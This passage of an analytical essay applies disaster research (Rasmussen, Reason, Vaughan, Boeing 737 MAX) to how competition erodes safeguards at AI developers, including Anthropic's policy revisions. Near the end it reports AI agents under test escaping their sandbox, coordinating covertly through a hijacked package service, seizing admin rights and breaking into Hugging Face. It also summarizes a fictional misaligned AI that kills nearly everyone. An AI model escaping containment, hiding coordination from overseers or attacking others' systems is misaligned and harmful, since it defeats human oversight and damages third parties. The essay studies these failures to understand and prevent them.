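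*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains in more detail how racing causes harm. It uses Joe Carlsmith's distinction between the capability level a developer can handle safely and the level it has reached. If racing developers replace their AI systems twice as fast, each generation has half as long to help with safety research, so less of that research is complete when the next generation arrives. This would weaken every safeguard that depends on the research, though the paper doesn't trace the effect to particular safeguards.

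*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) puts unsafe development races in a separate tier of "hazardous social conditions", which make the direct risks more likely. One direct risk is that developers fail to recognize that a system is misaligned. This structure is closer to Reason's account than the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues is, because the overview presents the race and organizational failure as parallel risks with a chapter each.

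### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen connected competition to people's everyday decisions at work. He had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe.

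People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random movements of gas molecules. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of safe operation, without anyone having to decide to be less safe.

Defence in depth makes this drift harder to notice. When someone breaches one defence, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. Whether the breach is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, and nobody sees all of them at once. Rasmussen concludes that when cost pressure dominates, the defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

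Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge capsizing shows how such decisions can be spread across many groups. A shipyard added equipment to the ferry, truck companies routinely loaded too much, and passenger managers accepted too many passengers, which all made the ship less stable. Other managers moved the ship to a route whose harbour needed a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to cut its own costs. Rasmussen argues that removing the final trigger would probably only have postponed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would have set it off.

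In a comparable hypothetical case, one team at an AI developer shortens a safety test by two days to meet a release date. A second team gives engineers wider access to a test environment because approvals take too long. A third raises the threshold for alerts because its staff can't read them all. Only the first decision has anything to do with a rival, and each looks harmless to the people who make it. The formula for joint failure in the discussion of Dung and Mai covers this case if the bad organizational condition is a general pressure to save time.

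Rasmussen therefore rejects independence. He writes that Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl did not result from "a coincidence of independent failures and human errors", but from organizations drifting towards an accident in an aggressive, competitive environment. Chernobyl, a Soviet power station, had no commercial competitors, but it was under production pressure, which is enough for his argument. A more serious weakness is his reliance on reports written after disasters. These reports leave out organizations that were under the same pressure but had no accident, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the drift ends in an accident.

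Rasmussen's account also explains why a good safety culture is hard to keep. He treats safety campaigns as a counter-pressure that works only while someone keeps applying it. Widening the safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt and use it up. He thinks it more promising to make the boundary visible, so that staff know how close they are to it.

### Whether a pressure that everyone knows about can be latent

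In Reason's usage, a latent weakness is one that is present but has not yet done harm. People may already know about it, as everyone involved at Zeebrugge knew that the docking schedule was tight. Race pressure can therefore be latent even though the heads of AI companies talk about the race in public.

Another reason the definition excludes race pressure is that the pressure is an incentive to make decisions that leave weaknesses, not a weakness itself. The shortened test is the latent condition, and the race is one possible reason for it. Two companies can face the same pressure and only one of them shorten the test, so an analysis that stops at "the race" identifies a motive but no weakness. Governments are a partial exception, because if a legislature could have required the same tests of every developer and decided not to, its decision is a latent condition in the ordinary sense.

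*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a decision made under race pressure. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company and government officials must choose between restricting the system and continuing to use it. In one ending they continue, with quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The monitoring works in this ending, but the officials fail to respond properly to its results. Like the story of the chief risk officer, the scenario is fiction and cannot show how likely such a decision is.

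### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its pause commitment and gave competition as its main reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest company safety framework based on if-then commitments. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks acceptable. The original 2023 policy was more direct about stopping. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

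The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

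Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

| Situation in version 3.0 | What Anthropic commits to |
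|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, not necessarily a delay |
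| Close competitors with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others but is not in the appendix. It describes the situation that people who worry about a race have in mind. "Highly capable" is also a high bar. In version 3.0, for AI research, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its page of policy updates that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This states an intention without obliging the company to pause. The two commitments to delay also depend on how Anthropic defines the threshold for automated research. It revised that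 definition in April and again in July, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if one pauses while the rest continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

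Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 7.8%, so a lone pause helps a little. It increases the total risk only if the company's absence raises the risk from each of the others to more than about 2.5%. The case for continuing therefore depends on how much a cautious developer reduces the risk from its rivals through its research, its example or its influence on laws. Anthropic offers some evidence of this influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and lawmakers in California and New York later required such frameworks. But Anthropic does not estimate the size of the effect, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an obvious interest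 in finding that it is large.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. The strongest protections might also be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

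Race pressure is only part of this. A monopolist would also have trouble with ambiguous tests and impossible security standards, although it could more easily wait until someone had solved these problems.

### Trust, and what the pledge did inside the company

The angriest objections concern trust. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, notes that the company could always revise the policy. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning a commitment the company could not undo. One commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did exactly this. If so, Anthropic had gained goodwill from a firmer promise than the one it had written. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling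 Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, also reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would break. They also note that Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without publishing similar reports.

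The pledge's effect on daily decisions matters more to the organizational question than whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Anthropic writes that it meant the old policy to be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and that this sped up work on its filters. In Rasmussen's terms, the policy was a counter-pressure, because it gave a product manager who wanted an earlier launch a reason to want the safeguards finished.

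Version 3.0 relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and acknowledges that work on them can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Missing a goal embarrasses the company but does not delay a launch. Because the roadmap covers security, alignment and safeguards against misuse, the reduced pressure to meet its goals could affect several future layers of defense at once. The clearest change to a single layer so far is in security. Protecting model weights against state attackers used to be part of a standard Anthropic set for itself, and is now a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund suggest a commitment to minimum staffing or spending on the roadmap's goals, a remedy consistent with Reason's work.

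A strict pledge can also create latent conditions. Because crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This put pressure on the tests, which every other safeguard in an if-then policy depends on. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to show how it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Outsiders can't tell whether the incentive influenced the decision about Opus 4.6.

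An earlier revision contains a better-documented case, in which a deadline in the safety policy itself weakened a specific safeguard, with no rival involved. The first policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The company also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, though it didn't blame the schedule for this and judged the risk to be low.

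### The pauses of 2026

Several leading companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, which suggests that race pressure does not fully determine what companies do. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which no longer had a general pledge to pause, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters later reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the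 planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

These decisions show that companies sometimes slow down while rivals continue. They are weaker evidence of how companies would treat a risk that has not yet caused an incident, because most of them followed incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The August pauses were also partial and lasted weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

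In the race models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, so no company has a special reason to avoid it. But in these incidents, where an AI system breaks into somebody else's network, the company that built it faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Caution then makes commercial sense even in a race, which may explain the pauses.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. If their capabilities are equal, both firms pause while those capabilities are only moderately above what safety research can handle, and race once the gap is too large. More dangerous technology, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make slowing down easier to sustain. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the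 other to do. Armstrong and colleagues' model could not capture this, because its teams choose a safety level once and never see how the others respond.

The paper takes its question from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, which is consistent with its reasoning in February. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that step. Employees gave a letter a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

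Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Their dissent matters more than their number suggests, because an equilibrium in which everyone slows down depends on each company believing that the others will. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His example supports his view for dangers that a company can find before release and would itself suffer from afterwards. It is much less reassuring about dangers that the company's tests miss or that mostly harm other people.

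## Two 2026 papers that apply disaster research to AI developers

Even when a company's tests find a danger, its managers can gradually get used to it. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch. Two papers from 2026 apply her idea and other disaster research to AI developers.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers tend to drift towards failure however capable their systems become. They think that safety teams, red teaming and scaling policies protect less than they appear to, because a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published two months earlier, in July, Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters. Both groups focus on organizational causes, but they disagree about whether this kind of analysis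 should be applied to an AI catastrophe.

### How a warning becomes normal

Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually accept a practice that violates a safety norm, because they have repeated it without a disaster. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, engineers documented erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the next flight easier to approve.

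Vaughan contrasted this with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety norm when they calculate that they will gain by it. In her account, the people who approve a dangerous launch sincerely believe that it is safe. A large fine that might deter a calculating manager therefore does little to change their minds, because they see no danger.

In Reason's terms, a lowered standard is a latent condition, and it weakens every later review that relies on it. But Barkett and colleagues build on Vaughan, Perrow and Dekker, and they don't cite Reason or picture safeguards as layers.

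The idea is hard to apply to AI because it requires an established norm to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. This may be more dangerous than drifting away from a good standard, but it is a different process and harder to document. The nearest substitute is a company's own published policy, which at least records what the company once promised.

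### Four mechanisms and the evidence from AI companies

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the literature on organizational failure and look for each in AI development.

The first of them, production pressure, gives people reasons to minimize the friction that safety work causes, until those who urge caution have to prove that a launch is unsafe. In AI, tests, red teaming and research into how models work can each delay or block a product. Barkett and colleagues point to competition between a few companies and to rivalry between the United States and China as sources of pressure. They also claim that the burden of proof has already shifted in AI, but they cite weak support for this: the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race and a 2025 preprint on cooperation between laboratories. A race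 model can explain why companies would want to shift the burden, but it isn't evidence of who has to prove what at an actual launch meeting. The pauses of summer 2026 suggest that companies sometimes put the burden on those who want to proceed, at least after an incident.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, a company may conclude that the model and the tests are good, and expect the same of the next model. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid. That is too strong, because a long safe record is some evidence of safety, though often much weaker evidence than people assume. The space shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last flight. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record alone could rule out only failure rates above about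 12%. Even that calculation assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and a more capable AI model may not resemble its predecessors.

Some companies have resisted false assurance. In 2025, for example, three strengthened their protections as a precaution. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 Hugging Face incident to show that the danger is no longer hypothetical. Containment failed in that incident, but this does not show that earlier successes had made anyone careless.

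Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labour and the chain of command keep safety information from people who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators handled routine anomalies informally because they could not treat each one as a crisis, so nobody analysed the anomalies together. For AI, the main evidence is the public departure of safety researchers, and Barkett and colleagues name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Their testimony deserves attention, but it comes from one company, and staff who are satisfied with their employer's caution have no reason to resign in protest. The testimony also fits structural secrecy poorly, because if executives heard a researcher's concerns and put products first, the information did reach them. Barkett and colleagues add that red-team findings may lack the authority to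 change a decision, citing two 2022 papers on red-teaming methods.

The last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, occurs as a regulator and an industry become more collaborative. Barkett and colleagues think it is perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, and their evidence for it is the strongest. The companies' public policies show that the companies themselves define the tests, run them and enforce the results. Expertise also accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders find it harder each year to check their work. However, "erosion" is a misleading word for this because AI companies never had a strong regulator.

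Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing because mechanisms that appeared separately in the historical cases now appear together. But their own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance. The Boeing case involves all four mechanisms, although they emphasize delegated oversight.

### How one commercial aim weakened several safeguards at Boeing

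When Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to modify its 737, first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The new model, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

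The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and named production pressure as one of its five central themes. In 2012, for instance, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the plane's electronics to save money, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

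According to these records, Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would make the new plane cheaper for airlines. The chief project engineer called this a design objective. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

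| Safeguard | What happened to it | Connection with avoiding simulator training |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny by the FAA | In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Stated in minutes, which warned of "a greater certification and training impact" |
| A calculated airspeed to compare with the measured one | Managers rejected it in 2013 | A stated reason, along with cost |
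| Pilot training | The FAA accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours | The aim itself |
| The flight crew's manual | Boeing asked the FAA in 2016 to let it remove MCAS, and the FAA agreed | Probable |
| A second sensor | MCAS relied on one | Indirect at most |
| An alert when the two sensors disagree | It did not work on more than 80% of the planes | None; a software fault disabled it |

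The first four rows are the clearest example so far of an organizational common cause. The safeguards were supposed to make up for one another's failures. The regulator should have noticed a faulty design, and the pilots should have recognized a sensor failure in flight. Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training gave it a reason to weaken both safeguards. An analyst who multiplied the chances of a design fault, the regulator missing it, and the pilots reacting too slowly would have badly underestimated the danger.

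Boeing had evidence that pilots might not cope if MCAS activated wrongly. In a 2012 simulator test of this failure, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. A company with no stake in avoiding simulator training might have required more training after this result.

Pilots could still stop MCAS if they recognized what was happening. The day before the first crash, the same plane had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The next crew had no third pilot with them, and the earlier captain had not recorded that his crew used the switches.

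MCAS's reliance on a single sensor has a different explanation, structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, since the information existed but the person who needed it did not have it. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the company kept the design. In March 2016 the chief project engineer approved a more powerful version without knowing that it used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

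Under delegated certification, the FAA authorized some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on its behalf, so the regulator's checks depended on Boeing. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered reported "undue pressure".

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but it doesn't explain the whole case. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), committee chair Peter DeFazio blamed pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street." The penalty in the Southwest contract would have given managers a reason to resist simulator training even if Airbus had fallen far behind.

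### Drift or concealment

Barkett and colleagues use Boeing to support a theory that doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a "culture of concealment" at the company. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though the company was not required to. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that the sensor alert didn't work, and drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 planes that it knew had this defect. Its chief technical pilot boasted of saving the company money by talking airlines out of simulator training.

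These decisions look more like calculation than like a slow change in what people consider normal. MCAS also had too short a history for normalization, because the MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. The theory fits the certification arrangements better. Boeing and the FAA had worked together for decades with generally good results, and Barkett and colleagues argue that the trust this created had replaced independent checks. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued, to reassure regulators, that MCAS had already worked on a military tanker, although the system differed in important ways on the MAX.

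After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials who had the estimate could hardly claim that the risk had become invisible to them, although the associate administrator for aviation safety later said he was not familiar with its details.

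Boeing's case therefore seems to combine calculation, drift and ignorance in different people, so a remedy for only one of these would not address the others. An engineer who doesn't know about the single sensor needs better information, while a manager who decides not to send a warning must be legally required to send it.

### Six lessons and the whole system

Kroll and colleagues adapt their title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about a car industry that blamed drivers for crashes and neglected the design of its cars. The AUC in their title, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model performs. They argue that a high score does not make a system safe, and they offer six lessons they think the AI industry has yet to learn.

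| Lesson | Past example | How it appears in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations perceive risk poorly | Challenger | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies develop products in rapid cycles and call it a race |
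| Staff hide bad news | Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Organizations pass responsibility down | Fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car | Companies blame the person who supervises the system |

The Silicon Valley Bank example is close to Reason's account. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed a dangerous exposure to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. The altered model was a latent condition because it left a hole in the bank's main means of detecting the risk.

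Like Hendrycks and Mazeika in 2022, Kroll and colleagues treat safety as an emergent property of the whole system, which can fail even when each part works as designed. They therefore object to multiplying small failure probabilities and ignoring the resulting risk because it is tiny. Boeing similarly judged it extremely improbable that one sensor would fail and the other would then give false readings, so it did not analyse that sequence, although it knew that a slow reaction from the pilots could be catastrophic.

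Chernobyl is a questionable example of an accident without a failed component or a broken rule. Kroll and colleagues rely partly on the operators' claim that they followed procedures, whereas Reason treated the accident as a series of violations. The general claim doesn't need this example, but the disagreement shows how much the lesson people draw from an accident can depend on which investigation they read.

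They correct a diagram by Hendrycks and colleagues that shows safety culture as one slice in a Swiss cheese model. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that a company can install. Culture determines which actions people consider legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on authority and incentives. They make the same point about internal critics, who may only create an appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence or influence. Experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't authentic.

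One of their positive examples comes from the technology industry. Under site reliability engineering, a discipline for keeping online services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once that budget is used up, engineers can delay new features without having to argue the case again. Executives can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Anthropic's original pause commitment similarly tied safeguards to a launch before anybody wanted a particular launch. Kroll and colleagues recognize that the comparison is limited, because an outage costs the company money immediately, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system may fall on other people.

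### Whether to study an AI catastrophe at all

Kroll and colleagues argue that the people who study existential risk have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored safety science. They want AI safety to focus on harms that are already happening, especially to marginalized groups, and they "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", as well as questions about hypothetical future inventions. One of their examples is a health care model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Its developers had worried about bias, but the model still underestimated the needs of Black patients, because much less is spent on them in the United States for equivalent conditions.

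The complaint about narrow solutions is fair to some of this research but not to the whole field. Dung and Mai, for example, deliberately leave out institutions, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave organizational risk a chapter, and Barkett and colleagues use the same disaster research while taking catastrophe seriously. The six lessons also don't depend on the size of the harm. If a rushed schedule leaves a filter poorly tested, the filter is weaker whether it is meant to block insults or instructions for a biological weapon.

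Kroll and colleagues' own method also gives a reason to include catastrophes. Systems safety starts by defining the losses people want to prevent, then looks for paths that lead to them. Analysts who leave a loss off the list have no reason to search for its causes. Kroll and colleagues want democratic discussion of which losses count, and some citizens would presumably include catastrophes.

The size of the harm affects how an organization can learn. Kroll and colleagues treat failure as normal, want accidents to be survivable, and recommend studying near misses and practising recovery. Barkett and colleagues fear that a sufficiently large AI failure might be impossible to recover from or even understand, which would rule out the kind of reforms that followed earlier disasters. If they are right, companies would have to learn everything from near misses and rehearsals.

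### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX are all disasters, like the cases Rasmussen used, so they cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hazardous projects end in disaster, and that all ten had the four mechanisms. If only 40 of the other 990 projects had them, then 20% of the projects with the mechanisms ended in disaster, which would make the mechanisms a strong warning sign. If 600 of the 990 had them, the figure is only 1.6%, slightly above the overall rate of 1%. Someone who studied three of the ten disasters could not tell these situations apart, because all three would have the mechanisms either way.

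Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the dynamics work, not how often they end in failure. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the conditions that produce catastrophe a "predictable output" of institutions under competitive pressure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in all five industries it covered. This suggests that normalization is common, but the more common it is among organizations that never have a disaster, the less it helps predict which organizations will have one.

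Kroll and colleagues have the same problem, though one of their examples suggests a rough comparison. After the US Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme to assure the quality of submarine hulls, it lost the *Scorpion*, whose overhaul it had shortened by omitting safety work. Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion* as covered by SUBSAFE, but the Navy had never certified it, and it has lost no submarine that it did certify. The certified submarines can therefore serve as a comparison group, but the *Scorpion* is a single loss, and investigators never established with certainty why it sank.

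Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that departures and policy revisions could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can inspect an eroded seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. The paper also treats companies and states as much the same, although their incentives differ.

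To tell whether companies are learning or normalizing risk, Barkett and colleagues propose coding successive versions of the companies' safety policies and comparing the changes with outside events. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the policies should become more permissive. Barkett and colleagues would also place former employees' accounts on the same timeline, to see whether independent witnesses describe the same change, and extend the method to governments.

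Anthropic's revisions show that this test is promising but difficult to apply. The 2024 change from testing every three months to every six followed a lesson about rushed testing, so it would count as learning, although it also made the schedule more permissive. The February 2026 version made Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, as the normalization account predicts. But Anthropic also gave reasons based on what it had learned, such as ambiguous test results. Anthropic wrote both explanations, and a researcher would have to decide which mattered more.

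### Remedies and the missing safeguard

Barkett and colleagues match their recommendations to the mechanisms. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that sets launch dates and to have the power to stop a launch, with no override for managers under pressure. Before each release, staff would imagine that it had failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Each more capable model would need its own evidence of safety, and managers would have to answer objections in writing. The paper also recommends outside evaluators who do not depend on the company for access or money, anonymous incident reports, and staged releases that go ahead only with positive evidence of safety.

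The power to stop a launch is probably the most important of these. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the general manager that production pressure was harming quality and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane. They met five weeks later. According to his testimony, when Pierson said the military would halt production in such a situation, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing continued to increase production, and Pierson had no authority to stop the line.

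Neither paper traces a hole in a named safeguard at a frontier AI developer to an organizational factor. Barkett and colleagues come closest when they say that red-team findings may not change a release, but they name no finding, model or release. Kroll and colleagues write that safety reviewers lack a veto and that companies rely too much on filters, but they give no case in which either problem let something through. Their health care example traces a harm to a decision, but that decision was about what the model would predict, not about a safeguard.

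Lack of access explains much of this gap. House investigators could connect Boeing's training aim with particular safeguards because they had emails, minutes and a contract. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues relied on published policies, resignations and other people's research. A researcher can identify a pressure from such material but will seldom learn which test somebody shortened because of it.

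## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what each account counts as a cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a command line to work through a task by itself, and one model can run as thousands of agents at once. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for the agents' actions and for several decisions by OpenAI staff, so outsiders can try to connect organizational conditions at a frontier developer with holes in particular safeguards.

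### From a missing file to Hugging Face's servers

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can break into software through a given weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They could still install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many agents shared the same login to it.

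The problem started in training on 12 May, when an agent whose task depended on an unavailable file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy traffic made it unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and installed a fresh copy, which wiped the messages.

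OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The earliest runs they studied began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached a public website by 00:06.

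Later on 8 July, agents built a new message board, where about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed on the internet. About 700 agents then took part in an attack that used exposed logins and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and code.

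Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate break-in on its internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the company's role on 21 July.

### Who knew about the message board

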